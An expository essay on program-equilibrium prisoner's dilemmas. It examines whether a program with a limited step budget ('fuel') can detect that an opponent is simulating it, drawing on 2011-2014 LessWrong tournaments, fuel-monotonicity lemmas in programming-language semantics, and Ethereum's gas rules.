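# Can a program tell that another program is simulating it? Limited computation and the fuel problem

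## Programs that play by running each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that picks the player's move. Each program receives the text of its opponent's program as input, so it can inspect the opponent before it answers. The most direct way to do this is to run the opponent's program. Running a program takes computing steps, though, and a contest held on a real computer has to limit them. As a result, a copy of a program that runs inside its opponent's computation has fewer steps available than the same program has when it plays for real. How much a simulation is worth as evidence of what the opponent will do depends on whether the copy can detect this shortfall and whether it can do anything about it.

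### The dilemma, and programs that read each other

The usual test case is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from a contest announced in 2011 by a reader of LessWrong, an online forum with a long interest in decision theory. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
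|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 7 |
| **Row defects** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 7 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason like this get 2 each when they could have had 4 each.

Handing the choice to a program does not help by itself. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on program games at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that a program that loops ten times and then cooperates is only a slow way of cooperating. Access to the other program's source code changes the game. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can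 read. Its solution to the dilemma is a one-line program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 4. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 2. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Tennenholtz calls a Nash equilibrium among programs a program equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) traces games of this type back to earlier work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

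The same device can enforce unequal bargains. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the steady cooperator averages 2.4 and the other player 5.2. The steady cooperator still does better than the 2 it would get if the texts stopped matching.

Comparing texts is fragile. An extra space breaks the match, and so does writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Two programmers who both want to cooperate end up with 2 each unless they agreed on every character beforehand. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the text-comparing program CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

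A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. One obvious way to find out what the opponent does is to search for a mathematical proof that it will cooperate, as the program by Barasz and colleagues does. The other is to run the opponent, and only this method creates a copy of the opponent that might behave differently from the original.

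### Two mimics

A mimic is a program that runs its opponent, giving it the mimic's own text as the text of the other player, and then plays whatever move the opponent returns. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so both get 4, and defects against one that always defects, so both get 2. A player who knows in advance that the opponent is a mimic has good reason to write a cooperative program, since the mimic will answer defection with defection. As Oesterheld notes, submitting a mimic works well when the other player writes a program afterwards.

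It fails when both players submit mimics. Call the two programs A and B. The machine starts A, which begins by running a copy of B. That copy begins by running a copy of A, which runs another copy of B, and so on without end. Every copy is waiting for the one it started to finish, so neither A nor B ever returns a move. Barasz and colleagues describe this infinite regress as the flaw in an otherwise natural strategy.

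The mimics' rules are consistent with each other. They are satisfied if both programs cooperate and also if both defect, but running the programs gives no way to settle on one of the two. If B is changed to play the opposite of the other program's move, no pair of moves satisfies both rules. Barasz and colleagues object to an earlier proposal to look for consistent pairs directly because there may be several such pairs, or none.

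One way to keep programs from getting stuck is to forbid loops. Tennenholtz's programs contain none, so they always halt, and Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, explains the restriction as a guard against each player simulating the other forever. The restriction is severe, given that the programs in Tennenholtz's proofs only compare texts and never run each other. Fortnow allows any program but reduces its payoff the longer it runs. A program that takes *t* steps has its payoff multiplied by δ^*t*, where δ is slightly below 1, and a program that never answers gets zero. He suggests thinking of δ as about 1 − 10^−12. At that rate, the payoff of 4 from mutual cooperation falls to 2, the payoff of instant mutual defection, after roughly 690 billion steps.

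Fortnow's penalty on computation time makes a pair of mimics unattractive, but it doesn't make them stop. In theory, a computation that never ends can simply be given a payoff of zero. Oesterheld's repair, a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and simulates otherwise, does make the chain end, though not within any fixed number of steps. Someone running a tournament can't wait indefinitely, so the practical answer is a hard limit on steps.

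### Fuel

Programmers often use the word "fuel" for a limit on the computing steps or time a program may use before the machine stops it. Fortnow finds hard limits artificial in general, because an answer after one hour counts as a success and an answer after 61 minutes counts as a failure. But hard limits do guarantee that every match finishes.

A simulated program runs on the simulator's fuel. Suppose the rules give each player 10,000 steps and a mimic uses 100 of them getting ready before it starts its opponent. The first copy can then have at most 9,900 steps, the copy inside it 9,800, and so on. The hundredth copy would have none. The fuel limit turns an endless regress into one about a hundred levels deep, and the program at the bottom stops before it gives an answer.

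Programs that run more than one simulation run out of fuel much sooner. A program's author might want to know what the opponent does if it predicts cooperation and what it does if it predicts defection, which takes two simulations that share the same fuel. If every copy does the same and splits its fuel evenly, the fuel for each simulation at least halves at each level. By the fourteenth level down, less than one step is left, even if the preparation uses no fuel.

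More importantly, limited fuel can make a simulation's prediction wrong. A program that makes no random choices always produces the same output from the same input, so with unlimited steps, any simulation that finishes gives a perfect forecast. With limited fuel, the budget acts as another input, one that appears nowhere in the program's text. A simulator might run its opponent with 9,900 steps, then play against it when it has 10,000. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it does if the opponent's programmer made its move depend on the number of steps available.

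For that to work, the copy has to be able to notice, which for a program means only that some part of its computation comes out differently when it has less fuel. It also has to be able to act on the difference by still returning a move afterwards. A program that measures its fuel by using all of it has noticed in some sense, but it can no longer return a move.

An author might want a program to detect simulation because the program can then score higher. Suppose it cooperates whenever it runs as a copy and defects at the top level, the real game where the moves count. A mimic runs a copy, which cooperates, so the mimic cooperates too and gets 0. The program gets 7, which is 3 more than if it had cooperated at the top level.

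### Yudkowsky's proposal

The question took this form in 2011, alongside a tournament that the LessWrong user prase had announced in *Prisoner's Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory*. The tournament repeated the political scientist Robert Axelrod's contests, with a fixed number of rounds in each match. It drew 21 different strategies, which could react only to an opponent's past moves and could not read its code.

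When the results came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder and later one of Barasz's co-authors, listed some variants he would like to see. In the one he found most interesting, each program would get a copy of the other's source code and 10,000 instructions per turn. If either program ran out, both players would score zero for that round. The rules would also supply a standard function for running a piece of code for a chosen number of instructions.

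That function also had a feature meant to stop the regress. If the simulated code tried to run a simulation of its own, the outer program could either allow a faithful simulation or have the function return a move that the outer program chose. A's author could then stop the chain after one level by having A run B, answer "cooperate" when the copy of B tried to run A, and see how the copy responded.

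Readers objected almost at once. One said that the copy of B would be responding to something that always cooperates, rather than to A, and a sensible program defects against that because 7 is more than 4. Another pointed out that B could include its own private version of the simulation function. If the two versions gave different answers, B could detect that somebody was tampering with its results, and hence that it was a copy. The proposal survives the second objection, since the outer program could always choose the faithful simulation. But whatever answers the outer program chooses, a faithful simulation still has to run on less fuel than the real game.

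The reader whose payoffs appear in the table above had the same problem while planning a contest in which strategies could simulate one another under a time limit. He said he had never found a good way to stop a strategy from using the amount of time it was given to tell that it was being simulated.

### Fuel is not the only clue

A program might have other grounds for concluding that it is a copy, such as the mismatched answers from two simulation functions or, more strangely, the identity of its opponent.

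Oesterheld describes a player who picks at random from a sequence of programs. The first, CooperateBot, always cooperates. Each later program simulates its opponent playing against the program before it, and cooperates only if the opponent cooperated there. A program facing CooperateBot earns 7 by defecting if the game is real. But the game may be a simulation run by a later program, and then defecting leads that opponent to defect in the real game. If the player uses only the first two programs, choosing CooperateBot with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*, a program that defects against CooperateBot gets at most 7*q* + 2(1 − *q*) on average. When *q* is below two fifths, that is less than the 4 it would get by cooperating with both.

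This kind of clue depends on guesses about who wrote the opponent and why. An opponent that seems too generous to be real is suspicious if a game theorist submitted it. Oesterheld's counterexample is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, which also cooperates unconditionally, but nobody put it there as a test.

A program can use clues from its resources without any theory about its opponent's author. The most obvious clue is fuel. Others are elapsed time, if the program has access to a clock, and the depth of the stack, the machine's record of unfinished computations, which grows with each nested simulation. If the rules give each program 10,000 steps and a program can establish that it started with 9,900, it is not playing the real game. This can be hard to establish. The first interpreter that a reader wrote along the lines of Yudkowsky's proposal had no instruction for reading how much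 fuel was left.

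## The 2011 fuel interpreter and the price of a probe

Prase announced the tournament in *Prisoner's Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory* and posted the results separately on 6 September 2011. In the comments on the results, one reader answered Yudkowsky's list of variants with a small working interpreter, written in Scheme, for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each program can read and run the other. Another reader soon objected that a program could easily tell it was a copy by checking how much fuel it had. The first reader replied that a program could check its fuel only by running out.

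The disagreement came down to how a single command works.

### A command called RUN

An interpreter runs another program one step at a time, so it can count the steps and stop at a limit. In the builder's interpreter, the RUN command did this. It took an allowance of fuel and a piece of code, and ran the code until the code finished or the fuel ran out. It then returned the amount of fuel left and the result, with the word "exhausted" in place of the result if the fuel ran out first.

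A program can use RUN to simulate its opponent and can choose which program the simulated opponent plays against. Program A can therefore check how B would treat a third program, such as one that always cooperates. The critic liked this feature and suggested that cooperative programs all agree to cooperate with any program that cooperates with the unconditional cooperator. A program loses 3 points by passing this test in a real game. A program that can recognise a simulation can pass the test there without losing points and then defect in the real game, so the critic had good reason to worry about fuel.

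The builder kept Yudkowsky's penalty for a top-level program that runs out of fuel. If a simulated program runs out while its simulator still has fuel, the simulator receives the word "exhausted" and continues running.

Programs had no obvious way around the fuel meter, and the builder described them as confined. A long computation uses more of the machine's resources than a short one, which in principle leaks information, but the builder said other programs in the system couldn't detect the difference because they ran deterministically.

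### Asking for 9,999 units

The critic proposed a very short program. It calls RUN with an allowance of 9,999 units on trivial code that cooperates immediately. The program cooperates if RUN returns "exhausted" and defects otherwise.

The idea is that a real player has 10,000 units of fuel and can hand over 9,999, whereas a copy has less and can't. The copy would get the result "exhausted" and cooperate, so the simulator would see a cooperative opponent. The real player would get an ordinary result and defect.

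However, the trivial code needs only a few steps, so a copy with 500 units has enough fuel to run it. The test can work only if RUN compares the requested amount with the caller's remaining fuel before it starts, and refuses if there isn't enough. The caller must also still be running after a refusal, with enough fuel to read the answer and act on it.

Even if RUN did work like this, a threshold of 9,999 would be too high. The real player has to take some steps before its request reaches RUN. If it takes more than one, it has fewer than 9,999 units left, gets the same refusal as the copy, and cooperates. A threshold of 9,950 would fix this by leaving the real player room for those steps, and it would still detect a copy that started with 9,900.

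The critic also wrote a version for simulators that give their copies a doctored RUN. This program first requests ten million units, far more than any player has. If the result is anything other than "exhausted", the program treats RUN as doctored and cooperates. Otherwise, it goes on to the 9,999-unit test.

Both of the critic's detectors fail in the builder's interpreter. RUN starts executing the code however large the request is, and deducts fuel as the code runs. The trivial code therefore finishes after a few steps and returns "cooperate", whether the caller has 10,000 units or 500. The shorter program never receives "exhausted", so it always defects. The longer one always cooperates, because it treats the result of its ten-million-unit request as proof of tampering.

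(This assumes that RUN charges for each step as the code takes it. If RUN deducted the whole allowance in advance, a copy that asked for 9,999 units would simply run out, which doesn't help its author either.)

The critic later explained the mistake, which was to think that the players ran as ordinary Scheme programs. The interpreter actually carried out every one of their steps, so reading the word "exhausted", comparing it with something and choosing a move all use fuel.

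### Two runs of an endless loop

To show what happens when a program tests its fuel, the builder replaced the trivial code with a function that only calls itself, forever. An outer program gives this loop 1,000 units of fuel and returns "true" if the result is the word "exhausted".

The builder first ran the outer program with 10,000 units. It returned "true" with 8,985 units left. The loop had used its 1,000 units, so everything else, including the call to RUN and the comparison, had used 15.

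The builder then ran the same program with 100 units of fuel. The loop used them all before reaching its allowance of 1,000, and the output was zero units and the word "exhausted". The builder remarked that the program never got back to its comparison.

Both runs produce the word "exhausted". With 10,000 units, the outer program receives the word, which means that the loop ran out of fuel. With 100 units, it means that the outer program itself ran out, and the word goes to whoever started that program. Here the builder started it from a keyboard, but in a match the simulator would start it and receive the word.

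The 100-unit run also shows that RUN doesn't check requests in advance. If RUN had refused to give the loop 1,000 units, the outer program would have received "exhausted" immediately and would still have had most of its 100 units left.

The comparison is therefore useless, because its answer can never be "false". A program needs 1,015 units to complete it, and the loop always runs out, so the result shows only that the program is still running. The rule "if the loop ran out, defect, otherwise cooperate" has the same effect as "run the loop, then defect".

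The builder claimed that running out of fuel is the only way to check, but added "unless I goofed". The claim is true only if RUN calculates the leftover fuel it returns by subtracting the steps used from the allowance it was given. Suppose a copy with 5,000 units of fuel runs some three-step code with an allowance of 9,999. Under this method, RUN returns 9,996, which is what the real player would get. But if RUN first reduces the allowance to the fuel the copy actually has, it returns 4,997, and the copy can work out its own fuel level after only three steps. The builder's two examples are consistent with both methods.

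### What a probe costs

A probe is a computation a program runs to determine how much fuel it has. If the builder was right, a program in this interpreter can probe only by using some fuel and checking whether it is still running afterwards.

Suppose a program runs twice on the same input, once with 10,000 units of fuel and once with 6,000. The program can't check how much fuel it has left, so its steps and memory are identical in both runs through step 6,000. The runs first differ at step 6,001, which only the larger budget covers.

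More generally, a program that has taken *n* steps can conclude only that it started with at least *n* units. To learn that it had at least *k* units, it has to use *k* of them, which leaves a real player 10,000 − *k* for the rest of its computation.

A program can count its own steps, but the count only shows how much fuel it has already used. Another reader in the same discussion suggested a counter so that a program could stop its analysis after 9,500 units and fall back on something simple. That works at the top level, where the program's author knows that the budget is 10,000. A copy with 6,000 units would run the same counter and run out of fuel 3,500 units before the cutoff.

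The builder made a similar point about programs that survive a probe. Survival shows that a program had at least enough fuel for the probe, but the probe has used that fuel, and the program still can't determine how much is left. After surviving a 5,000-unit probe, it could have 5,000 units left or three.

How large a probe has to be depends on how the opponent simulates. The mimic from the earlier example uses 100 units to prepare and gives its copy the other 9,900. To rule out being that copy, a program has to get past step 9,900, which leaves it with fewer than 100 units. If the mimic needed only 20 units to prepare, the program would have fewer than 20 left, and the builder's example needed 15 just to make one call and check the result. Opponents that divide their fuel equally between two simulations are much easier to deal with. Each copy has at most 5,000 units, so a program only has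 to use slightly more than half its budget.

Useful work also counts towards the probe, so not all of this fuel is wasted. If a program uses 6,000 units to simulate its opponent, it has also ruled out every budget below 6,000. Ruling out every budget below 9,000 then takes another 3,000 units.

### What a survivor can conclude

Nobody in the exchange calculated how strong the evidence from a probe is. The following illustration ignores the few units of overhead. Suppose that before the probe, a program is equally likely to be a real player or a copy, and that a copy's budget is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10,000 units.

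If 100 real players and 100 copies each burn 5,000 units, all the real players survive, along with about 50 of the copies. Of these 150 survivors, 100 are real, so a survivor has a 2/3 chance of being at the top level. If they each burn 9,000 units instead, only about 10 copies survive, and the chance rises to 10/11, or about 91%, but a real player then has only 1,000 units left.

For a probe of *k* units, the chance is 1 / (2 − *k*/10,000).

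| Size of probe | Share of copies that survive | Chance that a survivor is at the top level | Fuel left at the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 1/2 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5,000 |
| 9,000 | 1/10 | 10/11 | 1,000 |
| 9,900 | 1/100 | 100/101 | 100 |
| 9,990 | 1/1,000 | 1,000/1,001 | 10 |

On these assumptions, a program must give up nine tenths of its remaining fuel to improve its odds tenfold. The bottom row is probably unachievable in practice, since 10 units wouldn't cover even the 15 units of overhead in the builder's example.

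The results are quite sensitive to the assumptions. If there are ten copies for every real player, a program starts with a 1/11 chance of being at the top level, and surviving a 9,000-unit probe only raises that to 1/2. The spread of budgets matters even more. If there is one copy for every real player and every copy has 9,900 units, the chance stays at 1/2 until step 9,901, which only a top-level program can reach. A simulator that puts nearly all its fuel into one simulation is much closer to this case than to an even spread, so the table probably overstates how much a program learns by probing.

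Also, only the runs that survive the probe can use the evidence it produces. With the even spread and a 9,000-unit probe, 55% of all runs survive, and they have fairly good evidence that the game is real. The other 45% stop partway through. Stopping is conclusive evidence of a simulation, since no real player runs out before 9,000 units, but by then the program is no longer running.

The critic's plan required a copy to detect that it was short of fuel and then cooperate, but a copy that detects this by running out stops before it can cooperate. The same obstacle arises in programs without endless loops. As long as a program can't read its fuel meter, a run with less fuel either stops early or returns the same move as a run with more. The simulator does detect that its copy ran out, and what it does next depends on how its author chose to interpret that.

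Surviving copies are also a problem. About one survivor in eleven is a copy, and if the program is written to defect once it survives, the simulator sees the move that the program's author wanted to hide.

### Why the critic advised probing last

The critic had noticed that the fuel test might use fuel, and recommended putting it at the end. The program should work out its move first, then use the test to decide whether to return it. This is even better advice now that the test, which seemed to use little fuel when the critic wrote, turns out to use a lot.

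Suppose a program needs 1,200 units to analyse its opponent, but its author doesn't know this beforehand. If the program starts by burning 9,000 units, it has only 1,000 left for the analysis, so it runs out in the middle of the real game and both players score zero. If it does the analysis first and then burns another 7,800 units, it has still used 9,000 in total. It then has the same evidence that it is a real player, with the analysis finished and 1,000 units left.

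Leaving the probe until last also lets the program skip it. If the analysis shows that the opponent always defects, the program should defect whether or not it is a copy, so it has no reason to use thousands of units of fuel finding out. The probe is only worth considering when the program should make different moves as a copy and in the real game.

Running the analysis before the probe doesn't help a copy that runs out of fuel during the probe. A copy with 5,000 units can complete the 1,200-unit analysis and have "cooperate" ready to return, but then it starts the probe, runs out of fuel, and returns nothing. Its author would have preferred it to stop after the analysis and cooperate. But the copy and the real player have gone through identical steps up to that point, so an instruction to stop there would make the real player cooperate as well.

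The critic finally asked whether the builder planned to add a default move for programs that ran out of time and, if so, how the builder would deal with the equivalent problem. The builder hadn't considered it. Under such a rule, a copy that used up its fuel in a probe would still have made a move.

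## When a program can act on how much fuel it has

The critic wanted a program that cooperates when it is short of fuel and defects when it has plenty. Nobody can write that program in the builder's interpreter, as long as RUN computes leftover fuel from the allowance alone. This limit comes from a few features of the language and has little to do with Scheme or the prisoner's dilemma. A language that lacks any of those features may allow such a program.

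### More fuel, same answer

In a language that is monotone in fuel, extra fuel may let a program return an answer, but it never changes an answer the program returns with less. So each program and input has a threshold *T* and an answer *v*. The program returns *v* if it has at least *T* units of fuel, and nothing if it has less. (If the program never finishes, *T* is infinite.)

A language has this property if three things are true of it:

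- The program, its input and the steps so far determine the next step.
- A run inside another run depends only on the fuel that its caller explicitly gives it.
- A program that uses up its own fuel stops, and no instruction lets it catch this and carry on.

To prove this, we record everything in the machine's memory except the fuel meter, before the first step and after every step, and call these records state 0, state 1, state 2 and so on. Each state determines the next, because no step reads the meter.

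A program still goes through only one sequence of states when it starts an inner run. If it gives the inner run an allowance of 1,000 units, that number is stored in memory like any other. The inner run ends when it finishes or has taken 1,000 steps, and this happens at the same point in the sequence whether the outer program began with 5,000 units or 5 million. The outer program's fuel determines only how far along the sequence the machine gets.

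Let *T* be the number of the first state in which the program has returned an answer, and let *v* be that answer. A run with at least *T* units reaches state *T* and returns *v*. A run with fewer units stops at an earlier state, before there is an answer. This is the pattern in the definition.

If a program cooperates when it has 500 units of fuel, it needs at most 500 units to reach that answer, so it also cooperates when it has 10,000. No program in such a language can cooperate when it has little fuel and defect when it has a lot, however many simulations it runs.

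A program may still detect that an inner run has used up its fuel. A simulator needs this to stop simulating an opponent that loops forever. The proof only requires that a program can't detect that its own fuel has run out and then keep running.

The result means that if a copy with 9,900 units of fuel returns a move, the real player will return the same move with 10,000, provided that both get the same input and neither makes random choices. The simulator might not get a forecast, but any forecast it gets will be correct. The opponent's author can still choose the size of *T*, which determines whether the copy answers at all.

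### The same lemma in programming-language research

Researchers who prove theorems about programming languages use this property for a different purpose. They often define a language by writing an interpreter for it and treating the interpreter as a mathematical function. The software that checks their proofs accepts only functions that always finish, but an interpreter doesn't finish if the program it is running loops forever. *Clocked Definitions in HOL* (2018) describes how to fix this by giving the interpreter an extra number that acts as fuel. Every run then ends, and a program loops forever if it times out however large the number is.

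Owens, Myreen and colleagues, in *Functional Big-step Semantics*, do this for a toy language with loops like those in C. Their interpreter deducts a tick each time a loop repeats, and returns a special timeout result if none are left. They prove that if a program doesn't time out with a given number of ticks, then adding *k* more gives the same result, with *k* more ticks left over. It follows, as they note, that a program that times out with some number of ticks also times out with any smaller number. Together, these two facts are monotonicity in fuel.

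The lemma depends on how the interpreter handles a timeout. The toy language's break statement ends a loop normally, and the program continues after the loop. A timeout instead passes through every enclosing loop and ends the whole program.

If loops absorbed timeouts the way they absorb breaks, the lemma would be false. This one-line change to the interpreter would give the critic a working fuel test. For example, a program could set *x* to 0 and enter a loop whose body counts to 100 with an inner loop, then sets *x* to 1 and breaks. After the outer loop, the program returns *x*. With 100 ticks or more, it returns 1. With 50 ticks, the inner loop times out, the outer loop treats this as a break, and the program returns 0. It can still finish because only loops use ticks.

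Owens and colleagues also extend the language so that programs can print output as they run, and prove that a larger clock can only add to the end of that output. This guarantee does not stop a program's move in a contest from depending on its fuel. If the contest took the last thing a player had printed as its move, a program could print "cooperate" early and "defect" later.

In *From F to DOT*, Rompf and Amin (2015) use fuel to prove results about the type system of the programming language Scala. Their interpreter returns either "Timeout" or "Done" with a result. To define what a program does, they try 0 units of fuel, then 1, then 2 and so on, and take the first result that isn't a timeout. The amount that first succeeds is *T*. This definition would make little sense if more fuel could give a different result.

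Their fuel works differently from a tournament's, though. Each part of an expression gets one unit less than the whole, regardless of how much the other parts use, so the fuel limits how deeply calls can nest. Owens and colleagues use a single supply of ticks that every loop draws on, which is closer to a limit on steps. Both kinds are monotone, meaning that a run that finishes will also finish with the same result if given more fuel. Under the nesting limit, this is because an extra unit at the top gives every call below it an extra unit too.

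In this research, fuel exists only for the proofs. The programs have no instruction that refers to it, and adding one would be no use. But designers of working systems often have a reason to let programs check their resources.

### A meter that programs can read

Ethereum is a public blockchain whose computers all run the same programs, called contracts, and must agree on the results. Its fuel is called gas. The sender of a transaction sets a limit on how much gas it can use and pays for what it does use. A contract can read how much gas is left with the GAS instruction.

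With an instruction like that, the critic's program needs only a few steps: it reads the meter, cooperates if the number is below 9,950 and defects otherwise. If reading the meter takes five steps, a real player that started with 10,000 units reads 9,995, and a copy that started with 9,900 reads 9,895. In the 2011 interpreter, telling these two cases apart took more than 9,900 units.

The proof fails because a number from the meter is now in the program's memory. The two runs have different states from that step on, even though the program and the input are the same. The same thing would happen if the rules gave each program its budget as part of its input.

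A clock can serve as a meter if it counts from the start of the match. If the limit is 10 seconds and the clock already reads one second when a program starts, the program can tell that some other computation used the first second and that it has at most nine left. A clock that gives only the time of day is less useful, because the program would also have to know when the match began.

In 2013, LessWrong held a tournament of programs that could read each other's source code. Each program had 10 seconds to run. The organiser ran the entries in Racket, a language related to Scheme, and the rules referred entrants to Racket's clock function. Entrants could write programs that checked the time, though a program simulating its opponent might give the simulated copy a false clock.

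Measuring fuel in seconds also makes the budget unreliable. The organiser's first attempt to enforce the 10-second limit took about 18 seconds to stop an endless loop, because the thread meant to stop it woke up late. A program that needs about 10 seconds to return its fixed answer *v* might succeed in one run and fail in the next, even if it never reads the clock, because its running time *T* varies with whatever else the computer is doing.

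Some Ethereum developers want to remove the GAS instruction for reasons unrelated to games. *Removing gas observability in the context of EIP-3074*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, suggests deleting it or making it do nothing. Its main concern is contracts whose code specifies a fixed amount of gas for a call, which can break when the network changes how much gas an instruction uses. This had already happened to at least one project.

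But the post also describes a legitimate use. Sometimes one person signs a transaction and another submits it and pays for the gas in return for a fee. A dishonest submitter could supply enough gas to collect the fee but too little for the signer's action to succeed. To prevent this, the contract in the middle needs some assurance about how much gas the action will receive. The trick itself requires an inner run to fail for lack of gas while the outer one continues, and Ethereum's rules for calls make that easy.

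### Requests that the machine quietly reduces

When one Ethereum contract calls another, the caller can limit how much gas the call may use. Originally, if the caller set that limit higher than the gas it had left, the caller ran out of gas. This rule was harsh, but it meant that the called contract either got the full amount or never started.

*EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) changed this. After a series of denial-of-service attacks, Ethereum needed to charge more for instructions that read stored data, and the price of a call rose from 40 gas to 700. Existing contracts often requested all their remaining gas minus 40 for the inner run. At the new price, every such request would have been too large, and the contracts would have stopped working. Under the new rule, an excessive request no longer causes an error. The inner run gets the smaller of the requested amount and *N* − ⌊*N*/64⌋, where *N*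 is the gas left after paying for the call, so the caller always keeps at least ⌊*N*/64⌋.

A contract's behaviour can then depend on its gas even if it never checks how much gas is left. Suppose a contract requests 600,000 gas for an inner computation that needs 500,000, and returns one answer if the computation succeeds and another if it fails.

| Gas left after paying for the call | Gas the inner run gets | Inner run | Gas the caller has afterwards |
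|---|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 600,000 | Finishes | 140,000 |
| 510,000 | 502,032 | Finishes | 10,000 |
| 505,000 | 497,110 | Runs out | 7,890 |
| 320,000 | 315,000 | Runs out | 5,000 |

The contract's answer changes at exactly 507,936 gas. Below that, the inner run fails, and Ethereum reports the failure to the caller. The caller still has a few thousand gas, which is plenty to check the report and return an answer, since the simplest instructions use only a few units each. If the two answers were "defect" and "cooperate", the contract would defect when it has a lot of fuel and cooperate when it has little.

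Measuring fuel this way still uses a lot of it, since a caller that passes the test has used 500,000 gas. But a caller that fails can use its reserve to finish, unlike a copy that fails a probe in the 2011 interpreter.

The reserve was meant to prevent an attack that exploited Ethereum's limit of about 1,024 nested calls. An attacker could start a contract so close to that limit that the contract's own calls failed. Since a call now passes on at most 63/64 of the remaining gas, a chain of calls loses half its gas in about 44 levels, not counting the gas that the calls themselves use. Buterin estimated that chains would run out of gas at around 340 levels, long before they reached the old limit.

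Several later proposals would make contracts less sensitive to gas. The most developed, *EIP-7069* (Beregszaszi, Bylica and colleagues, 2023), introduces call instructions that don't let the caller choose how much gas to pass on. The inner run gets everything the caller has left, minus one sixty-fourth or 5,000 gas, whichever is larger. The proposal is part of EOF, a wider redesign of contract code that would also have removed the GAS instruction from contracts in the new format.

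Beregszaszi and colleagues say that with these instructions, sending more gas would always fix an out-of-gas error. Under the current rules it might not, because a contract can put a fixed limit on the gas it gives a call. This guarantee is useful but covers only half of monotonicity, because a caller can still give one answer when the inner run fails and another when it succeeds. The contract in the table would behave exactly as before, since the new instructions return a status code of 2 if the inner run uses up its gas, and the caller keeps at least 5,000 gas to respond with.

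The proposal includes something close to the command the critic imagined in 2011. If the inner run would get less than 2,300 gas, the call fails immediately and the caller keeps its remaining gas. A caller with less than 7,300 gas would therefore get a refusal while using almost no gas. But the threshold is fixed, so it wouldn't help a program distinguish 10,000 units from 9,900.

Banning the GAS instruction isn't enough to stop a contract's behaviour from depending on gas. The proposal itself acknowledges that out-of-gas attacks would become harder but remain possible, because someone can still arrange for a call to receive a particular amount of gas. *Ethereum is turning into a labyrinth of unnecessary complexity with EOF*, a forum post opposing the redesign, also points out that the 63/64 rule creates this dependence.

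A different proposal to Ethereum would address the source of the problem by letting a caller mark a request as strict. If the caller didn't have enough gas to meet a strict request in full, its own run would fail. An inner run would again either get exactly the gas its caller named or not start, as the proof requires.

Contracts can still read their gas. Blockworks' *Ethereum consensus shifts on EVM upgrade* reports that developers couldn't agree to include EOF in the Fusaka network upgrade. They had considered a compromise, Option D, which dropped the whole ban on reading gas and brought back the old call instructions, according to Ethereum's *eof option d summary*. Even that version didn't win enough support. By January 2026, Ethereum's list of proposals listed EIP-7069 as "stagnant".

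By contrast, the newer draft *EIP-8175* (Rakita, 2026) would add an instruction called TX_GAS_LIMIT, one of several that let a contract inspect the transaction it is part of. If the instruction returns the transaction's gas limit, as its name suggests, a contract could compare that limit with the gas it has left. Someone writing such a test wouldn't need to know the limit in advance, whereas the critic did.

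### Errors that a program can catch

During the 2013 tournament, a reader asked whether a program could find its position in the stack, since this would show whether the tournament or another contestant was running it. The organiser didn't know of a way. Another reader suggested calling functions recursively until the language raised its "recursion limit exceeded" error, then catching it.

The stack is a budget too, though it limits unfinished calls instead of steps. Suppose a language allows 1,000 unfinished calls at a time. A real player that starts with 5 in use can make about 995 more before the stack overflows. A copy inside an opponent that already has 40 in use can make about 960. The program counts its calls, catches the overflow error and compares the count with the one expected in a real game.

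A program permanently loses only time by doing this. When it catches the error, the unfinished calls end and the whole stack is available again. A program can't recover steps this way, which is why probing used up so much fuel in the 2011 interpreter.

Whether the suggestion works depends on the language. Python has a fixed recursion limit, and exceeding it raises an ordinary runtime error that programs can catch, like the one in Bailey's *Complaint about maximum recursion*, a mailing-list message from 2003. Racket, which the tournament used, lets the stack grow into the rest of the computer's memory, so programs have no small fixed limit to count up to. A designer who wants a recursion limit that programs can't use this way can make the error end the program.

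In 2014, another tournament on LessWrong ran into the problem by accident. Its players were Haskell programs that played 100-round matches. They couldn't read each other's code, but they could run each other. A command named "time" let them run something for up to a set number of microseconds and returned the result, or "Nothing" if the time ran out.

One reader posted a small player called TrollBot. It simulated its opponent playing against MirrorBot, one of the example players, for up to 10 milliseconds, then did the opposite of what the opponent did in the simulation. If the simulation ran out of time, TrollBot cooperated. The reader wrote it only to check that a more serious entry would defect against it, and was surprised when it beat that entry and most of the examples. TrollBot averaged 1,575 points in the first round of the tournament, just behind a program that always defects, which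 averaged 1,604.

The oddest result was that TrollBot beat SmarterMirrorBot 500 to 0 every time. SmarterMirrorBot also simulated its opponent against MirrorBot under a time limit, and cooperated if it couldn't get an answer. Another reader worked out that TrollBot and SmarterMirrorBot should cooperate throughout and get 300 points each.

A third reader found the cause. TrollBot sets a 10-millisecond timer and runs a copy of SmarterMirrorBot against MirrorBot. The copy sets its own 10-millisecond timer and runs MirrorBot against MirrorBot, which never ends because each keeps simulating the other. TrollBot's timer started first, so it goes off first. It raises an exception, a signal that interrupts a computation, which should stop the copy and everything inside it. TrollBot would then get "Nothing" and cooperate.

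However, the "time" command caught all exceptions, whichever timer they came from. The copy's "time" command caught the exception from TrollBot's timer and reported that MirrorBot against MirrorBot had run out of time. The copy cooperated, as its code required in that case, and finished before its own timer went off. TrollBot received "cooperate" and defected, while the real SmarterMirrorBot cooperated in all 100 rounds.

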